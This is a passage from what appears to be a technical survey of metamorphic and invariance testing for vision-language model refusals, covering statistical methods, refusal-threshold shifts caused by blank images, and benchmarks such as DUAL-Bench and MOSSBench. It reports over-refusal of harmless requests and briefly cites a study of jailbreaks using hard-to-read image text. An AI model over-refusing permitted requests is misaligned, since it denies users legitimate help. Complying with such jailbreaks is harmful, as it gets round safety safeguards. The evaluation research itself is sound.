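Testers often make several follow-ups from each photograph, because writing a new request takes more work than adding a new border. Suppose the 400 pairs came from 100 photographs, each with borders in four colours. If a model is about equally likely to refuse or answer for one photograph, its decision may change for all four colours, so the four pairs are not independent evidence.

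Treating the four pairs for each photograph as independent gives a 95% interval of 8.8% to 15.2% for the violation rate of 12%. If the four pairs always have the same result, the data contain no more information than 100 pairs, and the interval widens to between 5.6% and 18.4%. The correct interval is usually wider than the first and narrower than the second.

To find a 95% interval for the violation rate, the tester resamples by source photograph. A program draws 100 photographs at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs that belong to each photograph it draws. It calculates the violation rate, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval. Kaplan, whose tests used six wordings of each question, likewise resampled whole questions 10,000 times.

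The correction can be large. For DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, so a tester with several variants per photograph should either use one variant from each or resample by photograph for that comparison too.

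### Many relations and enough requests

Testing many relations makes it likely that at least one will appear to fail by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In Kaplan's results, two sets of responses from the same model were compared for each of 40 model versions. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interested behaviour excluded zero for two versions, which is the average number expected by chance alone.

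Holm's method corrects for running multiple tests. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of m values with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the border test was one of 40 and had the smallest p-value, its limit would be 0.00125, so its p-value of 0.0007 would still be significant. With 100 tests, the limit would be 0.0005, and the same result would not be significant. The count has to include every relation the tester tried, even those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that provides corrections for multiple tests and for grouped data.

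The number of requests should depend on the smallest effect that matters. Miller gives a general formula for comparing two sets of results on the same questions. For a shift of δ in the refusal rate, with a violation rate v and one run of each version, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v − δ²) / δ².

The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With v = 12%, detecting a 6-point shift takes about 250 requests, and detecting a 3-point shift takes about 1,040. Smaller tests can detect only larger shifts, so Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points.

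New requests usually improve precision more than extra runs of the same ones. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, while using the same number of runs to ask twice as many questions halves it. Two runs of each version are needed to measure repeat disagreement, but any further runs are generally better used on new requests.

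### Checking relations during operation

Relations can also be checked while a system is in use. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built a monitor for self-driving cars that makes an altered copy of each camera image and runs the steering network on both. Four of its relations reduce the brightness, increase the contrast, add noise or blur the image slightly, and require nearly the same steering angle. The fifth mirrors the image and requires the opposite angle. The uncertainty score is the distance between the angle that the relation predicts for the altered image and the angle that the network produces:

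u = |predicted angle − actual angle|.

The researchers set the alarm threshold in proportion to the highest score the network reached on its training images. To avoid alarms over a single odd image, MarMot combines the scores of several recent frames and gives the latest ones the most weight. It needs only one extra run of the network for each relation it checks.

On a small physical vehicle, MarMot detected up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and up to 100% of internal ones, such as a network trained on wrong labels. In simulation, it detected up to 54% and 88%, respectively. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm may be unnecessary, because the network may have steered correctly on the original image and gone wrong only on the altered copy. They argue that the disagreement still indicates uncertainty if the network should be able to handle the altered image.

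An application that uses a vision-language model could do something similar by sending each photograph with and without a grey border and passing the request to a person if the decisions differ. With the model in the example, the decisions would differ for 12% of requests, compared with about 5% if the same photograph were sent twice. A single request has no sequence of frames to average over, so the application would need more runs to filter out chance disagreements.

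A cheaper rule would be to answer only if the model answers both versions. Of the 400 requests, the 36 that the model refused only without the border would still be refused, and the 12 that it refused only with the border would now be refused too. The refusal rate would rise from 60% to 63%. Someone would have to judge how many of those 12 requests were harmful under the policy to tell whether the rule made the application safer or just less helpful.

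## What has been measured on refusals so far

The grey border in these examples is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how some other changes to an image affect refusals. In the most thorough study, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's refusals with and without a blank white image attached to the request.

The researchers tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of the models have a reasoning mode, which they tested both off and on, for a total of 22 model settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a public benchmark. Of these, 655 are harmful and 1,319 are harmless but sound risky, such as one about inventing an online persona for a prank.

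Each model received every request in five forms: as text alone, with a white image of 1,024 × 768 pixels, with one fixed photograph, with one of 20 everyday photographs, and with a long passage of neutral text instead of an image. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used no external filter. They used the open model Gemma-4-31B to classify each response as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer, and counted both kinds of refusal.

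### Sensitivity and threshold

A model that refuses more often after a change may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it may have become more cautious about all requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that requests vary in how harmful they appear to the model. Harmless requests form one bell curve on this scale, and harmful requests form another of the same width, centred higher. The model refuses every request above a fixed point.

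Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion c is the position of the fixed point relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A larger d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both. Zhang and colleagues call c the refusal threshold and define the shift caused by an image as

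Δ = −(c_image − c_text),

so a positive shift means more refusals.

Qwen3-VL-2B had one of the largest shifts. With text alone, it refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. The thresholds are

c_text = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52

c_image = −½ (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25,

which gives a shift of 1.25 − 0.52 = +0.73, the published value. The sensitivity fell from about 1.54 to 1.20. The model became much stricter and also somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. (Zhang and colleagues add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total, so that z stays finite if a model refuses everything. This barely changes the result here.)

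This analysis requires labels, because H and F are defined only once someone has sorted the requests into harmful and harmless. A violation count requires no labels but gives less information. If 100 requests change from answer to refusal, the violation rate is the same whichever kind they are. But if all 100 are harmful, the model has become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. If all are harmless, it has become worse, and if they are a mixture, the threshold has probably moved. OR-Bench labels whole sets of requests in advance, so Zhang and colleagues did not have to decide the correct response to each one.

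The same measures have been useful for text. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the system prompt mainly moved the criterion, while sensitivity depended strongly on the model.

### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, counting only shifts whose 95% interval excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven became looser. The table gives a selection.

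| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful requests refused, text → blank image | Harmless requests refused, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | +0.09 | +0.08 | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
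| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning off | −0.05 (not clear) | −0.08 | 79.8% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 19.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% |

The two 8B editions of Qwen3-VL have almost identical refusal rates with text alone, but adding the blank image raises the Instruct edition's refusal rate on harmless requests by 27 points and lowers the Thinking edition's by 23 points. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different training also moved in opposite directions, by −0.85 and +0.48. This suggests that the direction depends more on how developers finish training a model than on its size or basic design, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this and say that they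 cannot explain the direction.

In 14 settings, the blank image clearly changed refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, and in all 14 the two rates moved in the same direction, as a moving threshold would produce. But this does not describe every model, because sensitivity clearly changed in 11 of the 22 settings, falling in eight and rising in three. Pixtral-12B counts as looser, but the main effect on it was a loss of sensitivity, since it refused slightly more of the harmless requests and only half as many of the harmful ones.

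Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful, so harmful output increased by at most as much as refusals fell.

### What the averages leave out

The study reports refusal rates and threshold shifts, not violation rates, but its figures allow an estimate. For each set of requests, Zhang and colleagues also give the paired log odds,

L = log((a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5)),

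where a is the number of requests that the model refused only with the image and b the number that it refused only without it. The change in the refusal rate gives a − b, so the two figures together determine a and b.

For Qwen3-VL-2B on harmless requests, L is 2.47 and the refusal rate rises by 34.1 percentage points, or about 450 requests. Together, these figures imply roughly 491 new refusals and 41 new answers. The invariance relation therefore failed for about 532 of the 1,319 requests, a violation rate of 40%.

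With reasoning off, GLM-4.6V-Flash's refusal rate on harmless requests hardly changed, from 19.9% to 19.5%. But the same calculation gives about 107 new refusals and 112 new answers, so the decision changed for about 17% of the requests. The refusal rates alone, or the threshold shift of −0.05 alone, would not show that the image had an effect on this model.

That conclusion could still be right, because some of the 17% is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs differed even at temperature 0, but they do not report how many individual decisions changed between two runs of the same input. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the 17% is due to the image. For Qwen3-VL-2B, chance can explain little of the change, because it would not produce 12 times as many new refusals as new answers.

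### Repeat run and second judge

Zhang and colleagues repeated the text-only and blank-image tests and scored the second run for 17 settings. Fifteen of these had shown a clear shift in the first run. Between runs, the shift changed by 0.05 or less in 14 of the 15 and by 0.08 in the other. Most of the shifts are many times larger than these changes.

The smallest clear shift, +0.09 for Qwen3-VL-32B, is less certain. The second run did not include this model, and the published intervals do not account for variation between runs. It is also the only one of the 17 clear shifts that is no longer clear when the intervals are widened to correct for 22 comparisons.

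The choice of judge seems to have had little effect on the main result. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the first about whether the model had refused in 95.3% of 85,927 responses. It found clear shifts in 18 settings, of which 16 were also clear under the first judge, and all 16 shifted in the same direction. The judges' mistakes could produce shifts like these only if they favoured one version of the input.

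### Photographs, image size and filler text

For most models, photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image, so the effect is not a reaction to blankness. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with the shift from one photograph and 0.93 with the shift from 20 different photographs. The average size of the shift was 0.42 for the blank image and 0.43 for the photographs.

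Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was an exception, shifting by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the 20 photographs. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off was another. It showed no clear shift with the blank image but shifted by −0.38 with one photograph and −0.54 with the 20. Of the 22 settings, 20 shifted clearly with at least one of the three kinds of image.

The second run also varied the number of image tokens by using smaller or larger blank images or several copies. Depending on the model, the inputs ranged from 194 to 4,160 tokens. In the 15 settings with a clear shift, the shift did not reverse direction in any of the 54 combinations of setting and image input. In 11 of the 12 settings that allowed a smaller image than the standard one, the smaller image produced at least 77% of the standard shift.

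The strength of the effect differed clearly between the smallest and largest images in 6 of the 15 settings. For MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the shift grew from −0.74 with the smallest image to −1.22 with the largest. In tests that place a photograph on a canvas, such a model may refuse less when the follow-up has a larger canvas than the source, because of the extra empty space alone, wherever the photograph is.

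An image also makes the input longer, which could itself affect refusals. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the image with neutral text of the same number of tokens. In 9 of the 15 settings, the text moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in 2 it moved the threshold in the opposite direction from the image. In the remaining 4, the text had about as much effect as the image or more, so length alone could explain the image's effect there. The text came before the request, while the image usually came after it. Results were similar when the text came after the request, with the image having the clearly larger effect in 10 of 12 settings.

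### Where the image takes effect

Zhang and colleagues looked inside five of the models to learn how an image without content can change a decision. Their first argument is based on the order of the input. In 19 settings the image came after the request, so it could affect only what followed it, including the last few tokens before the response and the response itself. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of these settings.

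Next, they kept the image in the input but blocked all later tokens from using the image tokens. The table shows the refusal rates for three of the models. The rates for Qwen3-VL-8B come from only 100 requests.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
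| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |

Blocking also partly reversed the effect in a second version of LLaVA. The result for Kimi-VL was unclear. The rates did not return exactly to their text-only level, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining difference was a side effect of the blocking or came from the image tokens still taking up space in the input.

They also measured a refusal signal, a value in the model's internal state just before it begins to respond. On text-only requests, this value predicts well whether the model will refuse. With the blank image, the signal moved in the same direction as refusals in three of the five models. It accounted for 56% of the change in refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean. In MiMo-VL, it predicted about twice the change that occurred. In Kimi-VL and the other LLaVA, refusals rose but the signal did not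 move.

The most direct evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers calculated the average change that the image makes to the model's internal state at the last input token. Adding this change during 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it during requests with the image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at this one token therefore produces about half of the image's effect on refusals.

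Together, these results are good evidence that the image affects the final step, which determines whether the model refuses or answers. The evidence is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B and weaker for other models, because the last test was run only on Qwen3-VL-8B. That test used only harmless requests. For models that receive the image before the request, the tests cannot show whether the image also changes how the model processes the request.

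Some of the added refusals may have nothing to do with safety, because a model that receives an empty picture might decline for lack of visual evidence. Suresh and colleagues separate such refusals from safety refusals, but Zhang and colleagues' judge did not. Refusals for lack of evidence could help explain why refusals rose in two models whose refusal signal did not shift, although the published labels are not enough to confirm this. They cannot explain why refusals fell in seven settings.

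### The case that the text decides

Zhang and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that whether a model refuses depends primarily on the text of the request and not on the image.

Li and colleagues tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests, each under eight conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an everyday photograph, a harmful picture, and the text of the request drawn as an image in three styles. Five models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests under every condition. When they replaced the harmful request with an unrelated harmless one but kept the harmful picture, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

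They also searched inside the models for neurons, single values in the network, that drive refusal. Using text requests, they found 48 to 130 per model. Resetting these neurons to their average value on harmless requests lowered refusals of harmful requests by 43 points on average, and lowered refusals by 20 points when the request was neutral and only the picture was harmful. The same search with pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, and resetting those had no consistent effect. In a few models, though, resetting the text neurons seemed to remove the usual wording of a refusal more than the refusal itself.

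Li and colleagues have good evidence that the request matters more than the picture, and that refusals depend on a mechanism that can be found using text alone. Both points are compatible with a threshold for refusal that shifts when an image is present. The movement of a refusal signal derived from text suggests that a blank image could act on the same mechanism.

The two studies' data also agree more closely than their conclusions. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests with and without a blank image. Adding the image raised the refusal rate only slightly, from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. The image had a large effect only on harmless requests that sound risky, where Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the refusal rate from 50.3% to 77.6%. Li and colleagues did not test such requests.

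The harmful requests were only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, and the harmless ones came from a pool that models almost always answer. Both choices leave refusal rates little room to change. If the threshold shifts by 0.5, a refusal rate of 50% rises to 69%, but 98% rises only to 99.5%, and 2% rises to 6%.

Applying the threshold formula to Li and colleagues' own refusal rates gives a shift of about +0.58 for Qwen3-VL-2B and +0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with +0.73 and +0.52 in the blank-image study. The shifts for the three other models that appear in both studies are small and sometimes differ in sign between the studies. These estimates are rough because a few requests can change them noticeably when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, but the two models with the largest effects show the same pattern in both studies.

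Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to requests that models refuse with high consensus. It holds up well for those requests, and Zhang and colleagues' word for it, "incorrect", is too strong. Extending it to borderline requests would be a mistake. A tester who uses only blatant cases will find few violations from an added image, regardless of how the model handles less obvious ones.

### The style of the lettering

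The experiment by Li and colleagues also includes a comparison close to an ordinary invariance test. The three drawn versions of each harmful request show the same words in plain type, handwriting and a poster style. When the user's question was harmless and unrelated, all ten models refused less often with the poster than with plain type. The gap ranged from 0.9 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 18.5 for Gemma-4-31B, which refused 32.1% of the time with plain type and 13.6% with the poster.

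When the user also typed the harmful request, the style changed the refusal rate by at most 4 points. This again fits the idea that images matter most when the text alone does not determine whether the model refuses. Li and colleagues did not check whether the models could read the poster as well as the plain type, so poorer reading may explain part of the gap.

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found that models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with harmful requests more often when text in an image was harder to read but still legible. They studied deliberate attacks, so their results do not measure how ordinary blur affects refusals.

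### Changes of background, rotation and font in DUAL-Bench

DUAL-Bench is the widest direct test of changes to the image itself. Ren and colleagues ran it on 18 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google. For each of its 1,200 harmful instructions, they made a harmless counterpart by replacing the harmful words and keeping the sentence structure. Each instruction appears in black type that fills an image. The five altered versions put the text over a real photograph, put it over random noise, rotate it slightly, use a smaller font, or translate it into Chinese.

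The request is always to describe the image, so a refusal does not mean that the model declined a harmful request. A model could be very inconsistent on this task but quite consistent on harmful requests, or the reverse.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini were among the least stable models. Their refusal rates on the harmful images varied by more than 25 percentage points across the five changes. Llama 4 Scout's rate varied by more than 20 points, while rates for the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average. Most changes made models refuse more often, typically by 5 to 12 points.

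The random-noise background had an unusually strong effect on GPT-4.1, raising its refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82. With 1,200 images, sampling error cannot plausibly explain a rise of 12 percentage points. One possible explanation, which Ren and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that the model's safety training included noisy images and taught it to treat noise as a warning sign.

An average over several changes can hide a large effect of one of them. GPT-5-Nano belongs to the stable GPT-5 family, but the share of harmful images it described directly fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when the text was in Chinese. Translation changes the words as well as the picture, so it belongs with tests of wording and is a less suitable guide to what happens when someone moves or reframes a photograph.

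In a preliminary test of possible changes, the smaller font lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.34 on harmful images and from 0.92 to 0.72 on harmless ones. The harmless images give no reason for caution, so at least part of the drop probably came from misreading or some other general difficulty. Although a separate text-reading program could read the smaller font, the font did not meet the precondition that the content stays legible for this model.

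DUAL-Bench reports only average rates, with no count of how many individual images changed class. The averages do set limits on that count. If the refusal rate is r for the source images and r′ for the altered ones, the violation rate must lie between

|r − r′| and min(r + r′, 2 − r − r′).

For GPT-4.1, the noise background changed the decision on between 12% and 48% of the images. At 12%, every change would be from answering to refusing. At 48%, the model would have refused 30% of the images only with the noise and another 18% only without it. The published rates fit both cases, although they would be very different faults.

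Ren and colleagues also report no repeat runs. They set the temperature to 0 where possible, but GPT-5 did not support this, and a temperature of 0 does not remove all variation. The small fluctuations in the GPT-5 and Gemini families could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance. Running each existing image twice and publishing the decisions pair by pair could solve both problems.

### Which changes have direct data

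The recognition errors in V2R-Bench suggest that position and size should also affect refusals, but researchers have directly measured refusals under only some of the changes a tester would want to make.

| Change | Direct data on refusals | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Image before or after the request, in one model (Zhang and colleagues) | The same photograph in different places on a canvas |
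| Scale | Blank images of different sizes (Zhang and colleagues); smaller font (Ren and colleagues) | A photograph at different sizes on a fixed canvas |
| Compositing | Blank image or unrelated photograph attached to a text request (Zhang and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | A border, a larger scene, or a second picture beside the first |
| Background | Photograph or noise behind written text (Ren and colleagues) | A new setting behind the main object of a photograph |
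| Rotation | Slight rotation of written text (Ren and colleagues) | Rotation of a photograph |

The entry for position comes from a small comparison in the blank-image study. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by 27.6 points when the image followed the request and by 29.6 points when it came first. The order made little difference to the average, but the comparison covers only one model, and individual decisions may have changed in both directions.

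A short search of preprints found no refusal data for the changes in the last column. It also found no tests of image safety classifiers, the filters that screen pictures before a model receives them, under any of these changes. Such measurements may exist in sources the search did not cover, including developers' safety reports.

The tests also leave gaps in model coverage. The blank-image study used only open models without external filters, and the commercial models in the other tests date from 2025. The effect went in opposite directions in two editions of one model, so a result for an older model is poor evidence of even the direction of the effect in its successor.

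## Errors that invariance tests miss

Even complete data on these changes would leave some errors undetected. A model that refuses every request, including one for a bread recipe, passes every invariance test and every one-way test because its decision never changes. A model that answers every request passes them all for the same reason.

A more realistic case is a model that makes little use of images. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found something close to this in systems that edit pictures on request. The Gemini system blocked 87.1% of edits with a harmful purpose, but 24.2% of neutral edits, such as improving image quality, to pictures showing something like violence or hate. The GPT system blocked 81.6% and 22.4%. People may disagree about whether neutral edits to such pictures should be blocked, but a system whose refusals depend mainly on the wording will look stable in any test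 that changes only the image.

Models that answer questions use the image when the text alone doesn't settle whether to refuse. In their study of safety neurons, Li and colleagues paired neutral requests with harmful photographs and found refusal rates from 10% to 93%, depending on the model.

### When a relation cannot detect an error

In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) worked out which errors a metamorphic relation can detect. They studied vision-language models that read charts. A program draws each chart from a table of data, so a tester can edit the data and calculate how the answer must change.

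Let a be the correct answer and φ the change that the edit requires. If the tester doubles every value in the table, φ doubles the answer. Let e be a systematic error, a fixed rule that turns each correct answer into the one the model gives. The model then answers e(a) for the original chart and e(φ(a)) for the edited one. The tester compares the second answer with φ(e(a)), the required change applied to the model's first answer. The test finds nothing exactly when

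e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

which means that the error and the required change give the same result in either order.

Suppose a model reads every value as 7 too high, and the correct value is 10. If the tester doubles the data, the model's answer goes from 17 to 27 instead of 34, which exposes the error. If the tester adds 5 instead, the answer goes from 17 to 22, as required, and the error stays hidden. For a model that triples every value, adding 5 exposes the error and doubling does not. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two kinds of edit together expose every error of the form αa + β.

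An invariance relation requires no change, so φ(a) = a and both sides of the equation equal e(a). Invariance tests therefore miss every systematic error, however large. A set of data edits detects the same systematic errors with or without invariance tests. Invariance tests can still find errors that depend on the chart's style or the photograph's position, since those errors do not follow one fixed rule.

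### Applying the result to refusals

Khanbayov and Kurban do not discuss refusals, so the following application is not theirs. A model that can only refuse or answer has three possible systematic errors: always refusing, always answering, and reversing every decision. All three satisfy every invariance relation.

A change relation exposes two errors that invariance tests miss. Suppose a user asks a model to make the leaflet in an image more persuasive. In the source image, the leaflet recruits for a violent group. In the follow-up image, the tester has replaced the leaflet's text with a notice about a village fair. Under the policy, the model should refuse the first request and answer the second, so φ maps a refusal to an answer and an answer to a refusal.

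| Model | Decision on the leaflet | Decision the relation then requires on the notice | Actual decision on the notice | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | refuse | answer | answer | holds |
| Always refuses | refuse | answer | refuse | violated |
| Always answers | answer | refuse | answer | violated |
| Reverses every decision | answer | refuse | refuse | holds |

For the model that always refuses, e(φ(refuse)) = e(answer) = refuse, while φ(e(refuse)) = φ(refuse) = answer. The results differ, so the test detects the error. For the model that always answers, the two results are answer and refuse, which also differ. For the reversing model, e(φ(refuse)) = e(answer) = refuse and φ(e(refuse)) = φ(answer) = refuse. The result is the same in either order, so the test misses the error.

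The reversing model passes because the relation requires only that the two decisions differ. A single request with a known label would expose it. A tester who knows that the new text removes the harm already knows both labels, and can therefore check, without further labeling, that the model refuses the original request and answers the new one.

Each boundary-crossing edit needs its own follow-up test. If the tester replaces the leaflet with the fair notice and then adds a violent threat to the notice, the policy again requires refusal. The correct decision is the same before and after the combined edit, so the test misses all three errors. Khanbayov and Kurban prove more generally that testing two edits separately detects at least as many systematic errors as testing them together.

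Real errors are less uniform than these three. A model might refuse every request about medicines and handle other topics well, so the pairs need to cover each topic separately.

Models can also decide partly by chance. A model that refuses half of all requests at random shows no excess disagreement in an invariance test and satisfies the change relation in half of the pairs. Khanbayov and Kurban's proofs assume that a model gives a fixed answer to each input, and the two researchers offer only a conjecture for models whose answers vary between runs. Reporting the disagreement between repeated runs as well as the excess would reveal the randomness.

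### The chart-reading experiments

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B. They redrew each chart in eight styles and created as many as three edited versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model, answered 900 questions. In 97 cases it was wrong even though its answers largely agreed across the styles.

The edits caught 53.6% of these confident errors while also flagging 14% of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words caught 25.8%. The invariance test caught none by design, because the researchers had selected errors that pass it.

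Multiplying the chart values caught 57 of the 64 confident errors it applied to, and adding a constant caught 48 of 64, but swapping two labels caught only 2 of 31. If a model consistently confuses the bars for Peru and Canada, swapping those two labels cannot expose the error, and neither can swapping two unrelated labels. Cyclic relabelling disturbs more of these confusions because it moves every label one place along. It caught 66 of 150 label errors in charts with six labels, while swaps caught 8.

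Khanbayov and Kurban say this eightfold improvement closely matches their theory. Of the m! ways to rearrange m labels, a swap cannot detect 2(m − 2)! and cyclic relabelling cannot detect m. With six labels, that is 48 and 6 out of 720, a ratio of eight.

These numbers are for missed errors, not detected ones. If all rearrangements were equally common, swaps would miss about 7% of errors and cyclic relabelling about 1%. In the experiment, they missed 95% and 56%. Cyclic relabelling did better, as predicted, but the match between the predicted and observed ratios looks like a coincidence. The observed miss rates may be higher partly because the formula treats an error as detectable if it shows up for any label, while each test checks only one.

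The condition for an error to escape detection also applies to refusals, but these percentages do not. A refusal is not a number that can be doubled or increased by 5, and cyclic relabelling has an advantage only with five or more labels, whereas safety decisions have four classes. With two labels, the swap formula gives two models, the correct one and the one that reverses the labels. Detection rates also depend on which errors a model makes. Khanbayov and Kurban cite an older study of classifiers in which rearranging labels found the most faults and rescaling was among the weakest methods.

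### The price of a change relation

In the chart tests, a program calculates how the answer must change, but for refusals, someone has to know that the edit changes whether the policy allows the request. If the edit leaves some of the harm in place, a model that rightly refuses both versions will appear to break the relation.

The judgment is easy for the leaflet and the fair notice, and such obvious pairs are enough to expose a model that refuses everything. Testing whether a model's refusals match the policy in borderline cases requires pairs close to the boundary. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) describes collecting harmless but borderline images as expensive and difficult to scale, because people have to label each image and make fine distinctions. Editing existing images automatically also takes work, and Helbling and colleagues found that only about one in five edits passed their checks.

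### MOSSBench and newer pairs

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early source of harmless images that trigger refusals. It contains 300 requests, 100 of each of three kinds. Some images contain something that only looks dangerous, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit. Others oppose the harm they show, such as a poster against domestic violence. The remaining requests seem harmful only on an absurd reading, as when the image shows a girl holding a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

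The researchers also made harmful versions by adding explicit malice. Across 20 models, those that refused more of the harmful versions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, which is consistent with models having different refusal thresholds. The refusal rates for harmless requests, which reached 76% for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, are now out of date.

The labels are disputable for 9% of the samples, because most of the five annotators thought an AI system could not answer without providing harmful content. Several models refused fewer than 9% of the requests, so the differences between them may partly reflect disputed labels.

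Li and colleagues also looked for the causes of 30 refusals by two models. Giving the models a correct description of the image often helped when something merely looked dangerous. For the other two kinds of refusal, most remained even after the researchers also explained what the user wanted, so better image recognition would not have prevented them.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for safety training, still uses the benchmark to measure over-refusal. DUAL-Bench's harmless counterparts offer similar material for images of text.

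Newer pairs can differ much less. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built 60 pairs of images that are identical outside one small region, typically under 3% of the picture. In one pair, the item on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. The request stays the same, and each image is harmless by itself, but one combination is safe and the other is not. The researchers asked three open models whether each combination was safe. Their published counts give this breakdown of the 60 pairs:

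| Model | Both right | Both judged safe | Both judged unsafe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15 | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23 | 15 | 22 | 0 |

The last three columns correspond to the three systematic errors. A relation that required only different verdicts would catch 112 of the 114 failures and miss only the two reversals. Helbling and colleagues found the same order of frequency in their 1,510 pairs, where models most often judged both images safe and least often got both wrong.

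When models judged unsafe images safe, they could usually still recognize the hazard. In 61 of 78 of these cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about it. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse Glimmer-30B, did so in 47 of 56 cases. The questions were leading, such as "Is the traffic light red?", so the results may overstate what the models noticed on their own.

The verdicts are also not refusals, because a model that calls a situation unsafe might still help with it. The set is small because such pairs are slow to build, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues acknowledge.

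### Stable answers and shifting internal states

A model's decision can also stay the same while its internal state changes a lot. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, gave eight open models multiple-choice questions about images. They shifted, resized or rotated the images, or wrote short texts on them. They measured how far each change moved the model's internal state, as a percentage of the average distance between the states for two unrelated images.

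In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts, resizing and rotations moved the state by 4% to 9% of that distance. Text telling the model to choose a different option moved the state by 77.7% on average, yet the answer changed only 19.2% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the same kind of text moved the state by only about 18%.

The 77.7% needs some caution because it averages over cases where the answer changed and cases where it did not. It was also measured from the model's state while the model was writing its answer, so differences in wording count too. But when Wani and colleagues measured the state before the answer began, the text still moved it much further than the other changes did. Text that names an answer is also not a neutral change, so it should affect the state of a model that reads it.

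A large internal shift may mean that the model's decision is close to changing, but it is not itself a violation. Wani and colleagues did not establish how far the internal state can move before the decision changes. Measuring the shift also requires access to the model's internals, which testers of commercial models usually lack.

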